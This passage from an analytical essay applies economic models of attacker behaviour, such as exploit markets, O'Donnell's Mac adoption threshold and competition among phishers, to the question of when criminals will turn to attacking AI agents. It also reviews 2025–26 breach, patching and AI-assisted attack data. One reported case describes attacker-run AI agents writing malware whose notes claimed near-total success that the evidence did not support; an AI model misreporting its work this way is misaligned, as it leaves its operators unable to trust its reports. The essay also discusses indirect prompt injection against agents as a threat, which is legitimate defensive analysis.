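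The delay may have other causes, such as a shortage of people who can write reliable exploits or criminals' difficulty finding suppliers for all the parts of an attack. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. In about 90% of the records, the second attack targeted a plug-in (a small program that adds features to another one), while only about 2% involved servers. The two-year figure is therefore strong evidence about mass attacks on plug-ins around 2010, but much weaker for attacks on company networks.

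Allodi and colleagues note that criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards, by contrast, update their methods rapidly. This is probably because banks can quickly change the rules for millions of customers, whereas computer owners install patches one by one. According to research that Allodi and colleagues cite, it can take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable systems to be patched. Attackers can keep using an old exploit on the unpatched machines.

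*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), a forerunner of the study, similarly found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the targeted software was updated, rather than on how much time had passed or whether attackers knew about a flaw.

### How criminals buy and share new attacks

Mass attackers rarely write their own exploits. Many buy or rent them from the same sellers, so one seller can change what many criminals do by offering a new exploit.

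Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied this trade from inside a Russian criminal forum, called RuMarket in the paper. Joining took about six months because administrators checked that applicants were active in other hacking communities. Allodi then examined 89 exploits that sellers had advertised there in 38 packages between 2010 and 2017.

Some sellers offered standalone exploits for about $3,000 per package on average. The buyer had to do the rest, such as finding victims and delivering the attack. Others rented out *exploit kits*, which are web servers that attack the computers of anyone sent to them. The seller of a kit maintains it, adds new exploits and disguises the old ones, and may also supply the victims. Rentals typically lasted two to three weeks and cost about $700 on average. Forum members discussed kits far more than standalone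 exploits.

New exploits reached the kits slowly. Half of the standalone exploits appeared on the forum within 75 days of the flaw's public disclosure, but the median for exploits in kits was 294 days. Some standalone exploits later turned up in kits, and Allodi suggests that kit sellers may pick those that have proved most reliable. Technically skilled criminals may therefore use an attack many months before less skilled criminals can.

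Allodi also checked which of these exploits Symantec had detected in widespread use. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, gives the rule of thumb that the odds of widespread use double when the amount of discussion on the forum doubles, and halve when the price doubles. This is a correlation, and widespread use could be partly causing the discussion, since criminals probably talk more about exploits that are already making money. The sample is also small, as only 12 of the 78 exploits in this part of the analysis had not come into widespread use.

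### What would make attackers switch to agents?

This evidence points to three conditions that encourage attackers to switch methods, and economic theory suggests a fourth.

Old methods may stop working as defences improve. On RuMarket, the number of new exploits for Java plug-ins fell sharply after 2013, when web browsers began to block plug-ins and Java's default settings became stricter. Mass attackers choose methods that work across many targets, so better defences at a few companies won't make them switch. They would have more reason to target agents if most organisations secured their servers and accounts but left their agents exposed.

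If a company has both an unpatched server and a vulnerable agent, an attacker who can already break into the server gains no new victim by learning to manipulate the agent, so that company adds nothing to M in the formula. The agent is worth the extra effort only if it gives access to something more valuable than the server does, which would raise r.

A new method may also become easy to develop, as in the Internet Explorer case. Attacks on the software and accounts around agents are already easy to develop, because attackers can reuse their existing methods. TeamPCP, for example, used the same techniques on an AI gateway and an ordinary security scanner. Indirect prompt injection requires more new work, because the attacker also has to reach suitable agents and find a way to get paid.

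Someone could also turn the method into a product by packaging a set of hidden instructions, testing them against each new version of a popular agent and renting the service to criminals who know nothing about language models. Most customers would then avoid the fixed cost, but the seller would still have to recover it, and would need many agents that respond to the same attack. If RuMarket is a good guide, a cheap rental service that many criminals discuss would be a better sign of coming mass attacks than a researcher's demonstration that an agent can be fooled.

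Finally, returns from the old method may fall because too many criminals use it. Florêncio and Herley's example of a hundred attackers who all break into the same account shows how this could happen. A criminal with many rivals might accept a higher development cost to reach victims no one else is attacking. The evidence for this is thin because neither Symantec's records nor RuMarket's adverts show what individual attackers earn. Crowding could also push criminals towards other conventional targets, which are more familiar.

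### Does the two-year delay still apply?

The Symantec records end in 2013, before criminals could ask a language model to help write an exploit. If AI lowers the fixed cost, attackers should add new exploits sooner, and the delay could now be much shorter than two years. Even without this help, the age of exploits when they first appeared on RuMarket was falling by about 30% a year. But a shorter delay would not necessarily favour attacks on agents, since AI makes attacks on conventional systems cheaper too.

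An attack on an agent is also likely to stop working sooner than an attack on the software in these records. The provider of an agent can often protect all its customers at once, much as the banks did with cards, so a particular hidden instruction might stop working everywhere within days. The attacker would have to keep finding new wording, and maintaining the attack would no longer be almost free. Allodi and colleagues warn that attackers may behave differently if maintenance becomes a significant part of the cost. Criminals might then switch methods more often, or they might decide that agents are too much trouble. Attacks on agents that companies run themselves and seldom update would keep working for longer, which is closer to the old pattern.

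We can also infer little about targeted attackers from the delay. The Symantec study covers mass attacks, and Allodi and colleagues leave open whether their model could be adapted to targeted ones. If the only practical way for a state to get the documents it wants is through an agent, it has a reason to develop an attack on that agent now, however long ordinary criminals wait.

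## How widespread must a technology be before attackers bother with it?

A technology that few people use can be easy to attack and still not be worth the effort. Apple's Mac is the best-known example. Until the early 2010s, criminals wrote malicious software (*malware*) almost entirely for Microsoft's Windows. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University says this was because there were too few Macs to justify the work. Many Mac owners believed instead that their computers were safer by design.

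If attackers choose the targets that pay best, they should take an interest in a technology once enough people use it. The *adoption threshold* is the share of targets that must use the technology before attacking it pays as well as attacking the established alternative. One researcher calculated this threshold for the Mac before any large attack on it, so we can compare his prediction with what happened.

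### O'Donnell's model

In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when criminals would start attacking Macs. Andy Greenberg explained the central equation in a 2012 *Forbes* article.

Let f be the share of computers that run Windows, and treat all the others as Macs. O'Donnell assumes that every computer is worth the same to an attacker, that all Windows users run antivirus software and that no Mac users do. If antivirus stops a fraction p of attacks, an attacker who tries every Windows computer gets into (1 − p)f of all computers. One who tries every Mac gets into 1 − f. The two choices pay equally well when:

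(1 − p)f = 1 − f

Solving this gives f = 1 / (2 − p), so the threshold for the Mac is:

1 − f = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus stopped 80% of attacks, which puts the threshold at a Mac share of 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%. At that share, there are five Windows computers for every Mac, but antivirus protects four of the five.

In the model in *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016), a large installed base can outweigh good defences. In one example, Windows has 85% of the market, the Mac has 4%, and 80% of attacks on Macs fail. Attackers should choose Windows unless more than 99% of attacks on it fail.

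O'Donnell admits that he simplified a great deal, leaving out the cost of learning to attack a new operating system and treating an industrial control computer as worth no more than a home PC. David Harley of the antivirus company ESET, in WeLiveSecurity's *Mac Musings* (2009), accepted the economic argument but doubted the exact figure. He also recalled that virus writers had targeted Mac users more in the 1990s, when Macs were probably rarer in homes. Most virus writers then were hobbyists, who didn't need to recover their costs.

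### Flashback came early

TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) reported that commentators had predicted a wave of Mac malware since 2004 and that it had not arrived. Fortune's *Is Mac under a virus attack* (2011) reported that in late 2010 the security company Sophos saw one or two attacks a week on Macs and tens of thousands a day on Windows. In May 2011, Krebs on Security described a kit that lets people with little skill build password-stealing malware, which its seller marketed as the first crime kit for Macs.

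Flashback spread in April 2012 by exploiting a flaw in Java, which lets web pages run small programs. Oracle, Java's owner, had already released a fix, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and took another 48 days to patch it. ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) reports that Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, while Symantec puts the number at more than 600,000. Macs then made up about 11% of computers, well below O'Donnell's 16.7%.

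O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus having improved more than he expected, which makes Windows less profitable to attack and lowers the threshold. The table shows how sensitive the result is.

| Share of attacks that antivirus stops on Windows (p) | Adoption threshold for the Mac |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

At 90% detection, the threshold falls below the Mac's 11% share, and Flashback no longer contradicts the model. O'Donnell had already argued before the Flashback outbreak that better antivirus would lower the threshold, according to a 2011 article in Computerwoche. However, the article's figure of about 6% for 90% detection doesn't match his formula.

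However, nobody had settled on a new value of p before Flashback. Greenberg took 93% from a March 2012 test in which the weakest antivirus product detected 93.1% of 300,000 malware samples and the best detected 99.7%. Macs had passed the resulting 6.5% threshold years earlier, so the threshold alone doesn't explain why the attacks came so late. The cost of switching could account for the delay. But if we can choose p after the attacks and add a delay of any length, the model will fit almost any date. The test may also overstate p, since criminals can disguise a new program shortly before they release it.

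The Mac's share is uncertain too. TUAW cites estimates of 9.7% of new computers sold in late 2010, and between 11.7% and 17.6% of web users in several countries in early 2011. Scientific American puts the share at roughly 7% worldwide and more than 10% in the United States around the time of Flashback. With p at 90%, whether the model predicts attacks on Macs depends on which of these figures is used.

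Flashback may owe more to a temporary weakness than to the Mac's market share, because an unpatched flaw gave attackers an unusually good chance of success for several weeks. F-Secure, another security company, made a similar argument about an earlier boom in Mac malware, which criminals spread through malicious pages in Google's image search results. F-Secure multiplied the Mac's market share by the strength of this route and expected the boom to end once Google closed the route.

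A large outbreak also isn't necessarily profitable. Flashback's operators made money by replacing people's search results with advertisements. They installed the component that did this on only about 10,000 of the infected Macs, and Symantec estimates that it earned $14,000 in three weeks, or about $1.40 per machine. If every infected Mac had earned as much, the operators could have made millions of dollars a year. But they apparently failed the advertising companies' checks and never received the $14,000. Flashback is therefore evidence that criminals thought Macs were worth attacking at an 11% share, but not that attacking them was profitable.

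### A threshold for AI agents

We can extend O'Donnell's comparison to AI agents, as an illustration that goes beyond his work. Let s be the share of organisations with an agent that an attacker could reach. Let q_a be the chance that an attack on such an agent succeeds, and q_c the chance that an attack on a conventional system succeeds. Let r be the value of a successful attack on an agent divided by that of one on a conventional system.

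If each organisation had either an agent or conventional systems, as people in O'Donnell's model have either a Mac or a Windows computer, the two would pay equally well when s × r × q_a = (1 − s) × q_c. The adoption threshold, s*, would be:

s* = q_c / (q_c + r × q_a)

O'Donnell's result is the special case in which r = 1, q_c = 0.2 and q_a = 1.

But a company that installs an agent keeps its servers, mailboxes and employees. The attacker can still try a conventional attack on every organisation, so 1 − s drops out of the comparison:

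s* = q_c / (r × q_a)

This version can give a result above 100%, which means that no level of adoption is enough. The table compares the two formulas. The 8% success rate for agents comes from evidence on observed attacks, which a later section covers. The other numbers are invented.

| Illustrative case | q_c | q_a | r | Threshold if agents replace conventional systems | Threshold if organisations keep both |
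|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1 | 71% | None |
| Agent worth ten times as much | 0.20 | 0.08 | 10 | 20% | 25% |
| Better conventional defences, equal value | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 | 38% | 62.5% |
| Better conventional defences, agent worth ten times as much | 0.05 | 0.08 | 10 | 6% | 6.25% |
| Better agent defences, agent worth ten times as much | 0.20 | 0.01 | 10 | 67% | None |

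In the first case, every organisation is open to conventional attacks, which succeed two and a half times as often as attacks on agents. Attackers would therefore do better to ignore agents even if every organisation used one. The formula that treats agents like Macs gives a threshold of 71% because it leaves out conventional attacks on organisations that use agents.

If a successful attack on an agent is worth ten times as much as one on a conventional system, 25% adoption is enough. Under universal adoption, it has to be worth at least q_c / q_a times as much, which is 2.5 times in this example. At 10% adoption, it has to be worth 25 times as much. An attack on an agent that can approve large payments might be worth that much, but an attack on one that answers questions about opening hours would not. The actual value to attackers depends on who uses agents and for what.

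If better conventional defences cut the success rate of conventional attacks from 20% to 5%, the adoption threshold for attacking agents falls to a quarter of its former level. Agents can therefore become attractive targets without becoming weaker or more common, much as Windows antivirus made Macs more attractive in O'Donnell's model.

These calculations assume that an attempt on an agent costs the same as one on a conventional system. If it costs half as much, an attacker with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts, and the 25% threshold falls to 12.5%. They also assume the attacker picks organisations at random. If an attacker looks only at companies whose public code contains an agent's files, and 40% of those use a suitable agent, then s is 40%, however rare such agents are elsewhere.

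### What happens when attackers compete

In O'Donnell's model, all attackers target Windows until the Mac reaches its threshold, and then they all prefer the Mac. That would be reasonable if there were only one attacker, or if attackers didn't compete with each other. In practice, competition gives some attackers a reason to move to a smaller target with fewer rivals.

Arce's model allows attackers to divide between two platforms. Users choose a platform at the same time as attackers choose a target, and the market settles where the ratio of the platforms' shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the shares Arce quotes for April 2016, which were 91% for Windows and 7.5% for the Mac. To produce that ratio of about 12 to 1, attacks on Macs would have to succeed about 147 times as often as attacks on Windows. The model also leaves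 out competition between attackers, since an attacker earns the same from a platform however many others attack it.

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to a fishery that anyone can enter. New phishers keep arriving while the average return is higher than they could earn elsewhere, and the added competition lowers that return until phishing pays no better than the alternatives.

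The same reasoning applies to a choice between two kinds of target. Suppose that agents hold an amount V_a that attackers could extract in a year and conventional systems hold V_c, and that the attackers on each share its value in proportion to their effort. If E_a and E_c are the amounts of effort, attackers have no reason to move when:

V_a / E_a = V_c / E_c

Attackers then divide their effort in proportion to extractable value. If agents account for 3% of that value, they attract about 3% of the effort.

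For example, suppose 1,000 attackers share $100 million a year, $3 million of which comes from attacking agents. If 30 attackers target agents, everyone earns $100,000. If only ten do, they earn $300,000 each and the others earn about $98,000, so some will switch to agents. If 100 do, they earn $30,000 each, and many will go back to attacking servers.

The result is quite different from an adoption threshold, because a technology with a small share of the extractable value still gets some attacks. That share depends on what agents control as well as how many there are. If 20% of companies use agents but most of those agents control nothing a criminal could sell, their share of the value might be well below 3%.

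### Fixed costs, crowding and specialists

If developing a new method has a fixed cost, there is again a threshold below which attackers won't target agents. Suppose each attacker who targets agents has to spend $50,000 a year developing and maintaining a method. Attackers then earn about the same from either target when about 20 of the 1,000 choose agents, instead of 30. Each of the 20 takes $150,000 and keeps $100,000 after expenses. If agents held only $100,000 in total, even a lone attacker would keep just $50,000 and would earn more elsewhere.

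In this example, agents must hold about $150,000 a year, or 0.15% of the total, to attract their first attacker. That is far below O'Donnell's 16.7%. Because the threshold is a dollar amount, agents could become worth attacking as the total grows, even if their share of it stays the same.

The cost falls further if attackers share it. If one developer spends the $50,000 and rents the method to everyone who wants it, about 29 attackers will target agents, almost as many as with no fixed cost. There was no such market for Mac attack tools in 2012. In Scientific American, Antti Tikkanen of F-Secure says that criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows but had to build their own tools to attack Macs on a large scale. Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, adds that switching to Macs meant learning new skills and even new slang, and that it takes time to build a criminal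 community around a new platform.

Crowding affects the returns from attacking both agents and conventional systems. My example unrealistically assumes that a single attacker could collect all $3 million from agents. The first attacker can try only a limited number of targets, and most attempts fail. If agents are at 10% adoption, with q_a at 0.08 and r at 10, an attempt to attack a randomly chosen organisation through agents brings in, on average, 0.08 times the value of a conventional success. A conventional attempt brings in 0.2 times that value, so nobody starts with agents. If rivals get to 60% of the conventional victims first, the conventional return also falls to 0.08, and attackers have no reason to prefer either. Crowding therefore lowers the adoption threshold. If there are more unpatched servers than criminals can attack, there is little crowding and the threshold stays the same.

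Crowding can also shrink the pool of money that attackers compete for. Herley and Florêncio point out that someone who loses money to a phisher is likely to guard the rest more carefully, so each stolen dollar can remove more than a dollar from the pool. Past a certain point, more phishing brings in less money overall. If many attackers use the same trick against AI agents, the provider could also block it sooner.

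Attackers also differ in their skills. A criminal who already understands language models has less to learn and less to give up than an established ransomware gang, and may start while agents are still rare. Each group therefore has its own threshold, which spreads the change over time. If early specialists then sell their tools, they lower the threshold for everyone else.

Attackers with a particular victim in mind can ignore most of this. For example, the operators of SabPub, a 2012 Mac program described in ;login:, used it to spy on selected people.

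### The Mac after 2012

By 2015, O'Donnell's original figure looked more plausible. MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015) put the Mac's share near 17% and reported that the security company Bit9 + Carbon Black had found 948 new samples of Mac malware that year, compared with 180 in the previous five years. But more than half of the new malware only forced people to view advertisements, and a few months later Arce put the Mac's share at less than half of MacDailyNews' figure.

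Sample counts are also a poor guide to the number of attacks. *Characterizing tactics, techniques, and procedures in the macOS threat landscape*, by Lastanao Miró, Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez, analysed 57,636 samples from 2006 to 2024. The collection contains at least 862 samples of Flashback alone, several times Bit9 + Carbon Black's count of all Mac malware from 2010 to 2014. About 77% of the samples first appeared in 2023 or 2024. That suggests a steep recent rise, but part of the collection came from files uploaded in 2024, and criminals can generate hundreds of variants of one program.

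Other evidence also points to a rise, and to more serious crime. *The Mac Malware of 2025* (Wardle, 2026) finds that the most common new Mac malware is the *stealer*, which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and often leaves nothing running afterwards. 9to5Mac's *Trojan malware dominates Mac, now half of all detections, says Jamf* (2026) reports that, in data from 1.4 million Macs, advertising malware fell from 28% of detections to 5% in a year and a single stealer, Atomic, came to dominate. Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights March 2026* (2026) ranks Atomic and another Mac stealer joint second among all the threats it tracks.

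Criminals can now also rent the tools that Tikkanen could not find in 2012. Wardle describes a trade in which developers sell stealers and separate teams spread them through fake updates and advertisements. Moonlock (2025), which belongs to a company that sells Mac software, reports that the entry price of a stealer has fallen from $3,000 to $1,000 a month. It attributes the drop to competition after Atomic disappeared, but Red Canary's ranking suggests that Atomic soon returned.

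Attackers have not abandoned Windows, though. Acronis (2026) still finds threats to Windows much more common than threats to Macs. Kaspersky (2025) reports that 48% of its Windows users and 29% of its Mac users encountered a threat in the year to October 2025. Combining these rates with market share gives a rough test of the equal-returns argument. Marist's *The State of macOS Malware in 2025* puts Windows at about 70% of desktop computers and the Mac at about 13.5% in August 2025, so Macs are about 16% of the two combined. If Kaspersky's customers are typical, Mac users are about 10% of the Windows and Mac users who encountered a threat.

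That is much closer to a proportional split than to all or nothing. The comparison is rough, because encounters don't measure effort and we don't know how the value of a Mac compares with that of a Windows computer. Sophos's figures imply that fewer than one attack in 30,000 targeted Macs in late 2010, when Macs were around a tenth of computers sold. Sophos and Kaspersky count different things, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. The proportional split seems to have appeared only after criminals had built tools for the Mac and a market to sell them in, which took more than a decade.

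Wardle connects the growth of Mac malware to the growing number of Macs, and Moonlock's estimate that the Mac's share rose by 60% in three years supports this. However, the Mac's 13.5% share in 2025 is not much higher than the 11% that Greenberg used for 2012, while the malware has changed completely. Flashback made about $1.40 from each Mac that showed its advertisements, and its operators could not collect even that. A stealer can empty a cryptocurrency wallet within hours, and its operators don't need an advertising company to pay them. In the threshold formula, r rose much more than s.

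## Are conventional systems still the easier target?

A criminal considering an attack on AI agents will compare them with the targets already within reach. In the threshold formula, agents become more attractive when conventional attacks succeed less often. Evidence from 2025 suggests that conventional attacks were instead becoming more likely to succeed, because companies fell further behind in fixing flaws in their software.

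### How breaches began in 2025

The incidents in Verizon's 2026 report took place between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before, while phishing held steady at 16%. (These figures leave out breaches that came from mistakes or from insiders misusing their access.)

Abuse of login credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but a third of that drop is because Verizon now counts *pretexting* separately. In pretexting, an attacker uses an invented story to talk someone into helping, often over the phone. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16%. Attackers also use stolen credentials after they get in, and they abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

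Some of the rise in exploited flaws may come from Verizon's choice of sources. This year Verizon collected more data on large extortion and espionage campaigns, in which attackers can use one flaw against many companies.

Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, even though about 69% of victims didn't pay and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. If 31% of victims pay and half of those pay at least the median, a gang earns at least $21,700 per victim on average, counting those who pay nothing. This is a rough minimum, because the payment rate and the median payment may describe different groups of victims, but it gives an idea of the return that an attack on an AI agent has to compete with.

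### Companies patch more and still fall behind

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already exploited, which companies have strong reason to fix first. According to Verizon, companies fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

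The main reason seems to be the amount of work. The median company had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. One of Verizon's partners also supplied more than a billion scanning records, in which a flaw counts once for each place it appears. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detections of listed flaws | 296 million | 527 million |
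| Share still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Number fixed within 28 days | 216 million | 343 million |
| Number still open after 28 days | 80 million | 184 million |

Companies fixed nearly 60% more flaws within four weeks than in 2024, but the number they left open more than doubled. Some of this growth may come from companies scanning more machines, although the number of companies in the data stayed about the same.

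The share of detected flaws that companies fixed within a week hardly changed over four years. Between 60% and 70% were still open after seven days, regardless of the year or the company's experience, and Verizon suggests this may be close to a practical limit. An attacker who moves within a week of detection will therefore find most of these flaws still open.

Attackers can also keep using old flaws. Verizon looked at 991 listed flaws that attackers had tried to exploit in the past year. They targeted nearly half of these almost every day, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024. Many of these attempts probably failed, but they suggest that attackers still commonly use old exploits for years, as Allodi and colleagues found in records from before 2013.

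This supply of openings weakens the incentive to switch, because attackers with millions of unpatched systems still to choose from don't need a new method to find more victims or avoid competing with other attackers.

### What attackers use AI for

AI could change this comparison by making one kind of target easier to attack than the other. So far, attackers seem to have used it mostly to do familiar things faster.

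Verizon worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to study 793 users whom Anthropic had penalised for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. They matched each user's activity to a public catalogue of attack techniques, then counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. However, this method could not find entirely new techniques, because all activity had to fit an existing catalogue entry.

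Attackers used phishing to get into systems in 44% of the AI-assisted cases and exploited flaws in 32%. Phishing's share of all breaches has barely changed in several years, so AI may not have made phishing emails much more effective against companies. The share of breaches that began with a flaw did rise. Verizon finds it concerning that this happened while attackers were using AI to exploit flaws, but the data can't show whether AI caused the rise.

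*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's longer analysis, covers 832 banned accounts up to March 2026. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

That pattern began to shift during the year. Anthropic scores each account on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and how much harm could result. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six, as more attackers asked for help inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The data also cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so attackers who used other companies' models are missing.

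The highest score went to a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help, and they broke into government and critical infrastructure networks in several countries. They used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. The operation was new in how much of the work the AI did, but its victims were the usual targets of state spies.

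Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a similar criminal case. In May 2026, Sophos found about a dozen AI agents on a rogue device in a customer's network, writing malware and testing it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and cut weeks of work to days. In their notes, they claimed near-total success, which the evidence did not fully support, but the operator later deployed ransomware and stole data.

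Sophos concludes that AI speeds up familiar operations and that evidence of entirely novel attack types is "limited rather than absent". It also warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace. In this case, analysts could prove AI was used only because the attacker left the tools on a device they could examine. Any count of AI-assisted attacks is therefore likely to be too low.

### One unskilled attacker and 600 firewalls

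A campaign in early 2026 shows what AI can do for someone with little skill. Cybersecurity Dive reports Amazon's finding that a Russian-speaking attacker, or a small group, compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. That is about 15 a day. (A firewall is a device that controls the traffic in and out of a network.)

The firewalls' owners had left the management ports open to the Internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. The attacker exploited these basic gaps rather than a software flaw. Amazon's researchers say AI helped an unsophisticated attacker do this on a large scale.

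AI reduced the human attention each victim required, so an attack that would once have needed a team became what Herley calls scalable. The attacker used that advantage on firewalls. Anyone can find firewalls by scanning the Internet, which isn't true of most AI agents, and firewalls have the same kind of login page everywhere. This is only one case, and attackers who tried something similar and failed would probably never make the news.

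### Cheaper exploits against faster patching

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that AI will widen the range of conventional targets. If AI cuts the fixed cost of an exploit, attackers can profit from looking beyond popular products to neglected web services and old embedded devices.

AI tools also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects developers to build these tools into their normal work until code becomes harder to exploit than ever. Before that, he expects greater risk while companies repair the software they already have.

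The two effects can be compared using Allodi and colleagues' model. The table takes the earlier invented example, in which each machine earns the attacker $1 a month, and varies the cost of the exploit and how long a machine stays open to attack.

| Illustrative case | Development cost | Average time a machine stays open | Machines needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3,000 | 6 months | 500 |
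| Cheaper exploits only | $300 | 6 months | 50 |
| Faster patching only | $3,000 | 1 month | 3,000 |
| Both | $300 | 1 month | 300 |
| Both, with patching in about three days | $300 | 0.1 months | 3,000 |

In the fourth case, owners protect their machines six times as fast as before, but exploits cost a tenth as much, so attackers still need fewer machines than they did at the start. Conventional systems become less attractive only if the time they stay unprotected falls by a larger factor than the cost of an exploit, as it does in the last case.

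Each flaw that defenders find with AI can also give attackers a new opening. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was, then attack machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. This would hardly matter if every owner patched within hours, but Verizon's data show that most don't.

### Have attackers kept up with the new flaws?

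Verizon's figures can't establish which effect is larger. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, says the data predate the latest advances in AI models. The report warns that its assessment of AI might be out of date by publication.

In the first half of 2026, exploitation of software flaws grew much more slowly than their discovery. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) finds that newly disclosed flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while flaws newly known to be under attack rose by only 10%, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of disclosure, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

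Attackers exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate as flaws overall. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, identified 1,061 flaws found with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI. Of these, 126 had been published in the public register of flaws, and attackers had exploited one. VulnCheck concludes that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence, but adds that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so these numbers will grow.

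Data from later in the year show a clearer rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. It also reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which raised the monthly average of exploited flaws from about 11 to about 18.

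Part of this rise came from *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, which went from 8 a month to 11. Most of the rest must have come from flaws that were already public. Exploitation of those seems to have at least doubled, from under 3 a month to between 6 and 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published code and turn them into working attacks. That would be an example of the first effect, in which AI makes known flaws easier to exploit.

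Google also disagrees with VulnCheck about how serious AI-found flaws are. Half of the AI-found flaws Google identified let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's system, compared with 26% of other flaws. This may be because researchers often direct their AI tools at sensitive infrastructure. An AI research agent found one such flaw in a remote-access product made by BeyondTrust. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week.

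For the third quarter, the security company Rapid7 reports an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its exploitation. VulnCheck gives a median of 80 days, but it counts many older and less serious flaws. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 34 of the 43 newly exploited flaws Rapid7 tracked required neither a login nor any action by the victim. Ransomware still dominated the quarter, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026).

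Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that people confuse the boom in flaws found by AI with a boom in exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". He notes that only 8% of the threat reports his team tracked mention AI as part of an operation. This is weak evidence, because investigators often can't see when attackers had help from AI, and attackers could exploit many AI-found flaws without using AI themselves.

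The most recent count suggests that exploitation may now be catching up with disclosure. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Josh Bressers of VulnCheck puts the 2026 totals, as of mid-November, at 100,000 disclosed flaws and 1,363 known exploited ones. If he counted the same way as VulnCheck's report for the first half of the year, newly exploited flaws rose from about 83 a month in that half to about 190 a month since, and the exploited share stayed near 1.4% while disclosures rose sharply. But the two counts may not be comparable. The earlier one includes flaws from any year, while the later one apparently covers only flaws disclosed in 2026, and Bressers may also have used a broader definition of exploitation.

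If AI-assisted defence were already making conventional systems harder to attack, we would expect attackers to have fewer usable flaws, but Google's count of exploited flaws rose. That does not necessarily mean more victims, since attackers may use many of these flaws only briefly.

### The rush to patch

Software companies have released far more patches. The Next Web reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI for the surge. The Straits Times, citing figures from the security company Qualys, reports that Microsoft's monthly total had passed 1,200 by November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

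The US government has responded too. Sophos reports that in June CISA cut the deadline for fixing the highest-risk flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. That is close to the last case in the table, in which conventional systems lose their appeal to attackers. *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also opened a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI.

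But a patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and installing patches quickly is risky. In November 2026, a series of outages hit airlines, workplaces and online banking. The causes were still unclear, but security experts and US officials told Reuters (in a story carried by The Straits Times) that hurried patching was probably a major factor. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some patches for AI-found flaws have caused system failures.

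These outages could slow patching down again. A bank that loses its online service to a faulty update may test the next one for longer, which leaves the flaw it fixes open. Companies had already raised their patching output by nearly 60% in 2025 without keeping up, and the number of patches has grown much faster since then. The cheaper-exploits effect therefore looks larger for now, but that could change if software companies learn to install patches automatically without breaking anything, or if AI removes most flaws before the software goes on sale.

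### Where attackers would go next

Even if organisations patched every vulnerability, attackers would still have other conventional ways in. Patching would not have stopped the firewall campaign, which relied on weak passwords. Verizon also cites data in which 37% of organisations had at least one cloud administrator account without a second login check.

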